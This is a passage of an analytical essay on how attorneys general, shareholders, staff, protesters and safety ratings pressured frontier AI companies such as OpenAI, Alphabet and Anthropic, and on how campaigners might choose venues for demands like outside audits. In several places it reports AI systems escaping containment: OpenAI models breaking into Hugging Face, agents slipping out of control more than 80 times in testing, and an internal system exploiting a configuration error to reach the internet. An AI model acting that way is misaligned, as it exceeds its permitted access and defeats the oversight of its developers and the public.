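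The attorneys general also had aims of their own. Jennings's office credits the reversal to her "prompting" and Bonta's, and says that from the start she wanted to protect the safety mission and the nonprofit's control and to secure a fair price. These aims overlap heavily with the campaigners' demands. Bonta also won OpenAI's promise to stay in California, which neither of Not For Private Gain's letters was about. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that promise alongside the concessions on safety and charitable assets.

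Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, had sued in 2024 to stop the conversion. Bonta's office declined to join him, saying it did not see how his lawsuit served the public interest (Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. The case may still have made OpenAI more anxious to get the officials' blessing.

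Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets probably mattered more than the suit. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend him off, so the idea of letting the nonprofit choose the company's directors existed about two months before the April letters. But the need to prevent a takeover does not explain why directors must ignore profit in safety decisions.

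Microsoft's role can explain some of the losses. The company received a stake of roughly 27 percent and reached its own new agreement with OpenAI, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Its old rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, but under the new terms it keeps some commercial rights through 2032, even after AGI arrives. Giving a nonprofit sole control of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with that deal or with a stock-market listing.

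The officials were probably the direct cause of the reversal, since only they had the power to object. The campaigners more plausibly influenced the details. Their May letter asked for the mission to come first in everything and for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss directors and executives. The October terms put the mission first only on safety and gave the nonprofit the power to dismiss only directors. But Jennings says she was already working on the same problems. A draft of the terms from before the letter arrived would settle whether the campaigners influenced them, and neither office has published one.

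### How the terms worked in 2026

The agreement gave the nonprofit a year to find another director who would not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Not For Private Gain had asked for someone like him, independent and with relevant expertise. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, suggests the appointment may also have been a public-relations move after the Hugging Face breach. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, including two finance executives who joined in July.

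The *Report Card* also lists OpenAI's deals with companies in which its leaders own shares. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo all held equity in Cerebras. The agreement requires "robust" policies on conflicts of interest but does not forbid such deals.

Some criticism of OpenAI goes further than its agreement with California supports. The *Report Card* faults OpenAI for not staffing the safety committee properly and treats proper staffing as a duty under the agreement. The agreement lets the nonprofit demand the company's staff and resources free of charge, but it does not require the committee to have staff or resources of its own. Critics also noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on a tax form. The agreement refers to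 the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the change to the form does not by itself breach the agreement.

The committee's best-known power, to halt releases, would not have prevented the breach, which began in an internal test before any release. But the committee also oversees safety in model development, so the attorneys general could reasonably ask what it knew about the test.

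In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to reopen the deal. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of the board's independence. Bonta had agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had disclosed all material facts, and the coalition argued that evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit suggested OpenAI had omitted some. Musk lost on 18 May, when the judge accepted an advisory jury's finding that he had sued too late (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). His suit failed to win the $150 billion and the removal of Altman that it sought, but it made public the documents that the coalition then used.

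The agreements helped OpenAI too. A few weeks before the trial, the company told both attorneys general that Musk's case could undermine what they had negotiated, and asked them to investigate him (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. A campaign that wins a compromise from an attorney general may therefore make it harder for others to win more in court.

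Both offices have since turned to enforcement. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the breach a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's November lawsuit names both the company and the nonprofit as defendants. It relies on general state law rather than the 2025 agreement and asks the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

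The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with material already public. If that is right, the quarterly meetings have not given Bonta's office the "timely information" that the agreement promised. OpenAI replied that it had dealt constructively with his office and that every major AI lab faces the same problem.

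Attorneys general in other states have no charity to supervise, but they can use consumer law. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about matters including advertising, health data and its treatment of minors (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Attorneys general also lobby. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) mentions a letter in which Bonta and colleagues from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. A group that persuades an attorney general may therefore gain an ally in other venues.

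### The arithmetic at Alphabet

Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed company, so campaigners cannot use charity law to influence it. They can buy its shares and put proposals to its annual meeting, but its dual-class structure limits what they can win. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares, which insiders hold, carry ten, and Class C shares carry none.

According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which takes its totals from Alphabet's Form 8-K, Class B stock made up 6.9 percent of the shares at the June meeting but carried 58.9 percent of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together controlled 52.7 percent of the votes. If every Class A shareholder had voted for a proposal and no Class B shareholder had, it would have received only 41.1 percent.

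The practical limit was lower still because many Class A holders did not vote. Assuming all Class B shares were voted, Class A holders cast about 4.0 billion of the 12.4 billion votes on each shareholder proposal, so even their unanimous support would have yielded only about 32 percent.

| Shareholder proposal | Official result | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
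| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the last column is an estimate. It assumes that every Class B holder voted against the proposals, which gives the highest possible figure for outside support. If some Class B holders voted in favour or did not vote, support among Class A holders was lower than the estimate. Directors and executives held 92.2 percent of Class B. If all the other Class B holders had backed the proposal on AI data, support among Class A holders would have been only about 21 percent.

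The founders' votes clearly blocked the proposal for equal voting. They did not decide the outcome of the AI proposals, since even the most generous estimate puts support for each well short of half without the founders' votes. These proposals asked for reports or a change to a committee's charter, and none would have stopped or delayed a model. Alphabet's outside shareholders apparently either were not persuaded that even these steps were needed or trusted the board's answer that its existing arrangements were enough.

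The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the proposal on AI data, while funds with church, labour or ethical investment ties filed most of the others. Investors who supported the data proposal may have been worried about privacy or copyright rather than catastrophic risk, so the 12.2 percent does not measure support for frontier AI safety.

### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

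Like Alphabet, Meta has shares that carry ten votes each. They give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes, so a proposal he opposes cannot pass. Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote and have no majority owner, so a proposal can pass there. In December 2024, about 36 percent of votes at Microsoft favoured a report on where the company gets its AI training data. That is close to the upper estimate of support for the similar proposal at Alphabet.

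Even a winning proposal would usually be advisory. Directors can ignore a majority vote, though they then risk losing their seats if outsiders hold most of the company's votes. Alphabet's directors run little risk as long as the founders support them. John Hennessy, who chairs the committee that oversees Alphabet's governance, won re-election with 85 percent of the vote. Without Class B shares, his support would have been about 54 percent, estimated the same way.

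### The regulator steps back

Companies can leave some shareholder proposals off the ballot, such as those that deal with ordinary business or repeat earlier proposals. They used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, whether it would object to an omission. In November 2025 the staff announced that it would stop giving its view on nearly all such requests for the season ending in September 2026. The main exception was for proposals that might be improper under state law.

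The rules on exclusion stayed the same, but a group that thought a company had broken them now had to negotiate or sue. A large pension fund can afford a lawsuit over one proposal more easily than a small charity can. The companies also took on some risk, because they could no longer cite a letter from the regulator if a court disagreed with them.

Dual-class shares can also keep a question off later ballots. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a company may exclude a proposal that got less than 5 percent at its first vote, 15 percent at its second or 25 percent at its third within five years. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the proposal on AI data will return in 2027. But the proposal got 12.3 percent in 2025 and 12.2 percent in 2026, so Alphabet could apparently exclude it. Without the founders' votes, it would probably have cleared the 15 percent threshold. The proposal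 for equal voting got 31.1 percent, so it can return.

### What a losing vote can achieve

A shareholder proposal makes the board explain itself in public. Alphabet's board had to say why it opposed writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter, and it pointed to a Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only proposal that could be said to have influenced the company. But the committee more likely resulted from a shareholder lawsuit over Alphabet's antitrust troubles, which the company settled in 2025 by promising to create such a committee.

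Votes can also leave a record that a company was warned. A company that has argued for years against proposals on a risk will find it hard to claim later that nobody had raised it. Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The activists lost every vote that Zuckerberg opposed, and the sequence does not show that they caused the settlement.

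### What listings would change at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Its seven co-founders will control a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use it. The ordinary shares carry the other 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders also own many of those. A shareholder proposal cannot pass without some founders' support, but four of the seven are enough to direct the special share. Campaigners might do better to seek the support of four founders than to collect votes from investment funds.

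Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Outsiders have no vote on who the trustees are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust can check the founders only while the employees agree with it.

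Listing requires Anthropic to publish its finances and main risks, which private companies do not have to do, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Its prospectus warns that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning gives managers some protection if they hold back a model and the share price falls, but it does not oblige them to hold one back.

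Listing on a stock exchange also makes a public benefit corporation easier to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders normally need 2 percent of the shares to enforce the company's duty to balance profit with its public purpose. At the $852 billion valuation that CBS News gave for OpenAI in May, that stake would cost about $17 billion. Once a company lists, shareholders need only $2 million worth of shares between them, which a foundation or a group of wealthy donors could afford. They would still have to persuade a court that the directors had failed to balance the interests at all, which is much harder than showing that they had balanced them badly.

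OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, then postponed it. After a listing, its nonprofit would still appoint the directors, and the company would need the nonprofit's approval to create new voting rights over the board. Public investors could vote with the other shareholders to remove directors, which would require a two-thirds majority. With their October 2025 stakes, the nonprofit (26 percent) and Microsoft (27 percent) could together block any removal. If only the nonprofit objected, removing a director would take about nine-tenths of the other votes.

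OpenAI does not have to give Bonta 21 days' notice of a listing unless it comes with a change that requires notice. Campaigners who want him to use the listing as an occasion to revisit the agreement, as EyesOnOpenAI does, will have to ask before OpenAI files publicly. After that, new shareholders will have bought in on the existing terms and will have a reason to oppose any change that costs them money.

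## Staff, customers, protesters and published safety ratings

Most people who want an AI company to behave differently own no shares in it and have no attorney general backing them, but they can still threaten things it needs. Staff can leave or discourage potential hires, and customers can switch to a rival. Protesters and published safety grades can damage its reputation and give legislators a reason to intervene. A company may legally ignore this pressure, known as private politics, so the result depends on how much ignoring it would hurt the company.

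Staff probably have the most leverage, because few people can train a frontier model and the companies compete to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious motive to believe this, and he does not name a practice that spread this way.

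### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from admitting it existed, according to the Vox article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars (Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*).

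Sam Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents with such terms, signed by Altman and other senior executives. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for agreements in which each side had promised not to disparage the other.

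OpenAI's release of former employees from exit terms they had signed is the clearest success of staff pressure on a frontier developer. Altman said the company was already rewriting its exit papers, which may be true, but it released those employees only after the story broke. OpenAI also gave up little. It said it had never carried out its threat to take back equity, and keeping the threat would have worried every current employee who held equity.

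At least one rival made a similar change. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would not enforce past non-disparagement agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. However, the Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing such an agreement.

In June 2024, 13 people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter accusing AI companies of retaliating against staff who speak out about safety. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their warning that companies were stifling criticism and oversight. California's SB 53 later gave legal protection to some AI company employees who speak out about safety.

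### Open letters and resignations in 2026

Several researchers resigned in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, and two of xAI's co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). There is no sign that these departures changed any company's safety rules, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous training that same month.

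Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI went on to sign a military contract despite the employees' request.

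A larger letter followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,171 signatures at an early count and 1,386 later, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026).

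This letter asks only for the ability to slow down, though news reports often described it as a call for a slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab, so it isn't a case of staff against management. The companies had little trouble agreeing with it. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work and Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", while Meta declined to comment (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Google replied that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

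The letter was addressed to the US government, which was much less receptive. On 8 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

That week Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Such resignations are fairly common, but this time senior colleagues who stayed agreed in public. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

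Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then made similar statements. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Some staff also urged their executives to pause development. A former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments (The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026)).

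*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk. Coxon's warning was not much stronger than Sharma's in February, but it came after the Hugging Face breach, which had given the public a concrete example of what he feared. His colleagues' support also made him harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee.

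Staff pressure has also worked on a narrower demand, when the outcry at OpenAI stopped Greg Brockman's second gift to Leading the Future.

### The promises made at Seoul

Campaigners can also hold a company to its own promises. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. They would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they carried this out, including whether governments or other outsiders were involved in testing.

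Some signatories missed the February 2025 deadline by more than a year. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral, another signatory, had not yet published a full one. The commitments contain no formal penalties, so neither company has faced one.

The best-documented complaint was about Google. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. The card was short, and Google published a fuller one later that month. In June, about 60 people joined a protest by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

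The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and disclose who had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It had earlier said that the March release had no model card because the release was "experimental".

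Both sides could defend their reading because the Seoul text does not define deployment or set a deadline for reporting on individual models. Google published a safety report for its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, in the month it came out. The campaign may have contributed, but Google had also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to document their top models for regulators.

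Companies also rewrote clearer promises. In a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on. OpenAI had added an exception in April 2025 that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

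Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the resulting voluntary rules as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The companies' argument about rivals has some merit, but it weakens the pledge most when competition is fiercest, which is when campaigners would most want to rely on it.

### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known published rating of frontier developers. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents and companies' survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against fixed standards rather than against its competitors. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published the average and kept individual grades confidential.

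| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |

A low grade can embarrass a company in front of recruits, customers and officials, and news coverage tends to concentrate on the worst marks, as in Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*. However, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*.

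Four of the five companies in the table had better grades in 2026 than in 2024, but there is little evidence that the index caused the improvement. Several published or updated safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Meta's grade rose partly because its framework became more detailed, but SB 53 had required large developers to publish one since January 2026. Showing that the index mattered would take an example of a change that followed one of its recommendations and that no law required.

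The grades are also a crude measure. Anthropic kept its C+ after dropping its promise to pause, even though the reviewers called such retreats a "moving goalpost". Its score of 2.66 out of 4.3 was just short of a B-. Perhaps it did better in other areas, but a company could fairly conclude that breaking its best-known safety promise would not lower its grade. The index comes from a campaign group, and one of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which lobbies for AI laws. These ties don't make the grades wrong, but they give a badly graded company an easy excuse to ignore them.

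### Hunger strikes, marches and a boycott

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. He ended the strike after about a month without winning any concession. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet stopped after just over two weeks.

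Trazzi had a more modest demand: he wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis said something close to this in January 2026, four months after the strike, when an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause that everyone joined. His answer counts as a public statement on the scale of responses, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

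In July 2026, hundreds of people marched with the group Stop the AI Race to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to demand that the companies pause the training of new models and that governments sign an international treaty. The group planned to stand outside Anthropic every day until its demands were met, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026). Some marchers were tech workers, and one had lost his copywriting job soon after his employer adopted AI. The companies have since slowed parts of their work, but none has agreed to stop training new models.

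A boycott of ChatGPT had a quicker result. When OpenAI announced its military contract at the end of February 2026, the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their subscriptions. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day, while Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

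ChatGPT fits Baron's description of a vulnerable target, since its users can switch to a rival in minutes. But the 1.5 million participants that the organisers claimed early on were less than 1 percent of its users. OpenAI also faced pressure from its own staff, some of whom had signed the letter on military AI, and from critics of the contract in Congress and the press. The boycott probably helped to change the wording, but OpenAI kept the contract. The boycott was also not about dangerous models, and customers may be less willing to leave over a risk they have not yet seen in any product they use.

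### Whether disruptive protest costs support

Protesters who block a road or an office door may attract attention but lose sympathy. In six experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had people read about movements that used milder or more extreme tactics. Readers supported a movement less when its tactics were highly disruptive or harmed others, largely because they identified less with the activists.

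One group's radical tactics can increase support for a moderate group in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found this in two experiments on animal rights and climate change with 2,772 people, reported in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. Radical demands alone did not have that effect.

A study of a real protest supports the same conclusion. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The increase was small, and other causes are hard to rule out because the study had no control group.

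These studies did not cover AI, and they measured public sympathy rather than companies' decisions. They suggest that protesters who block doors do little harm to public support for a group asking for audits, and may even increase it, though the protesters probably lose support themselves. Peaceful marches and hunger strikes are much less disruptive than the tactics that reduced support in the experiments, so being ignored may be a bigger risk for them than a backlash.

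### The slowdowns of 2026

From August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began doing some of what staff and campaigners had been asking for.

| Date | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking; its safeguards needed work |
| 12 September | Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like that of employees | AI was speeding up AI research; the Hugging Face breach |
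| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An internal system had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet |
| 18 November | OpenAI said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when necessary | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |
| 30 November | Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no particular incident |

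In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on models intended for release (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). On 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and by 9 September it had released Astra to the public.

Anthropic's delay may also gain less time than it seems to. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a six-week delay to one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

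The promise of outside evaluators may matter more, because evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its other promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman said OpenAI would also use outside evaluators (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*), and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. The White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry.

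OpenAI also changed its rules for future training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". In November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

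### Why the companies slowed down

The companies' own incidents are the best-supported explanation. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published the same day, listed the breach as one of two developments behind the changes. The September pause followed directly from another containment failure.

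OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and OpenAI found that its model Astra might have reached it. This precise promise apparently worked, which makes the weakening of other companies' pause pledges look more important. OpenAI still decided for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold and when it was safe to resume.

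There is also some evidence that staff pressure influences companies. Nolan reported that both companies had paused some training partly in response to the July letter. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his first essay four days later. In it, he gives AI-driven research and the Hugging Face breach as his reasons. His detailed plan for evaluators probably took more than four days to prepare, and Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow down. Coxon may have influenced the timing of the essay more than its proposals.

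Fear of federal regulation explains less. In September the administration was telling companies not to slow down, and President Trump mocked their leaders for asking for rules that could bankrupt them (WLRN). But OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House in August that it was delaying Astra, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Both companies knew that officials could stop a release, and state attorneys general were already investigating the breach.

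Commercial motives are harder to interpret because they can favor or discourage a slowdown. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and some critics took Amodei's first essay for marketing. Alberto mentions this reading in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* without adopting it. A coordinated slowdown could also protect the leaders' position, and Amodei wrote that it would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. But a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives this as the reason no company wanted to go first. Executives also worried that an agreement among themselves would break antitrust law.

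On 24 November, more than two dozen sources told Axios about fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic that their strongest unreleased models could not be released safely. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading that day, possibly for reasons unrelated to the warnings, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

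Some of the staff in that report wanted training to stop altogether. Amodei rejected that demand six days later, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by updating a policy, and it could not do the same with a limit adopted by Congress.

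## How to choose a venue and the order in which to approach several

A group that wants something firmer than a company policy could try a state legislature, Congress, a standards committee or several of these, but few groups have the resources to work in all of them. A group can choose in six steps: state what it wants, list who can grant it, score each venue, check what opponents can do next, choose an order, and set a date to stop or move to another venue. Outside audits of frontier developers are a good example because campaigners have pressed for them in nearly every kind of venue.

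### Venue shopping

Political scientists call the search for a more favourable decision-maker "venue shopping". The theory comes mainly from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who argued in their work on American nuclear power that an industry can come to dominate the officials who deal with it, but that other institutions remain "avenues of appeal for the disaffected". A decision in one venue can also spread to others. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of the American tobacco settlement, which grew out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied.

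Groups often choose venues without carefully comparing them. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad. She found that venue choice can be experimental, and that groups also pick venues that suit their identity and organisational needs. *Shopping in the political arena*, a survey of charter-school advocates in three American states, found that most were drawn to any venue already working on their issue. Officials there are already paying attention, but they may act without another group's help.

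A poor first choice of venue can still be useful. *The adaptive venue shopping framework* (Ley and Weber, 2015) argues that new groups use their early choices to gain resources and learn what works, then change venues. Established organisations are more likely to be held back by habit. Canada's pesticide companies had always lobbied national and provincial governments, so they were unprepared when towns began to restrict lawn chemicals. An industry representative recalled having "zero clout, zero energy" at the local level. Habit may similarly lead an AI group staffed by lawyers to favour lawsuits, or one staffed by engineers to favour standards, so it helps to compare the alternatives in writing.

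### The ask and who can grant it

"Outside audits" is too vague a request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company rather than just its models. Level 4 would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, but neither it nor level 3 is feasible yet. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

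Illinois's audits are narrower because they test compliance with the law and with the developer's own safety framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told WTOP News that a company could follow its framework completely and still release something risky. A group that wants more could ask for an annual level 2 audit of every large frontier developer, with a published summary. It should also write down the weakest version it would accept before anyone offers a compromise.

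No single venue controls every part of a demand for AI audits. A legislature can make audits compulsory, a regulator can decide who is qualified to perform them, and a standards committee can define what they must cover. A company can let an auditor in without waiting for any of them. Campaigners can use the lists of actors and powers in *Advanced AI Governance* to check for venues they have missed. Government buyers, for instance, are easy to overlook, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that they should require audits of the AI they buy.

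### Scoring the venues

The checklist of venue features, such as veto points and divided leaders, helps a group estimate its chances. It can then combine that estimate with four other inputs:

**Score = rise in the chance of success × how binding the result is × share of frontier developers covered × years it lasts ÷ cost**

The rise in the chance of success is the chance with the campaign minus the chance without it. Bindingness runs from 0, for a promise that nobody will keep, to 1, for a rule that an authority reliably enforces. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

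| Input | State legislature | Standards committee | Single company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance without the campaign | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance with the campaign | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Rise | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| How binding | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Share of developers covered | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Years it lasts | 6 | 8 | 2 |
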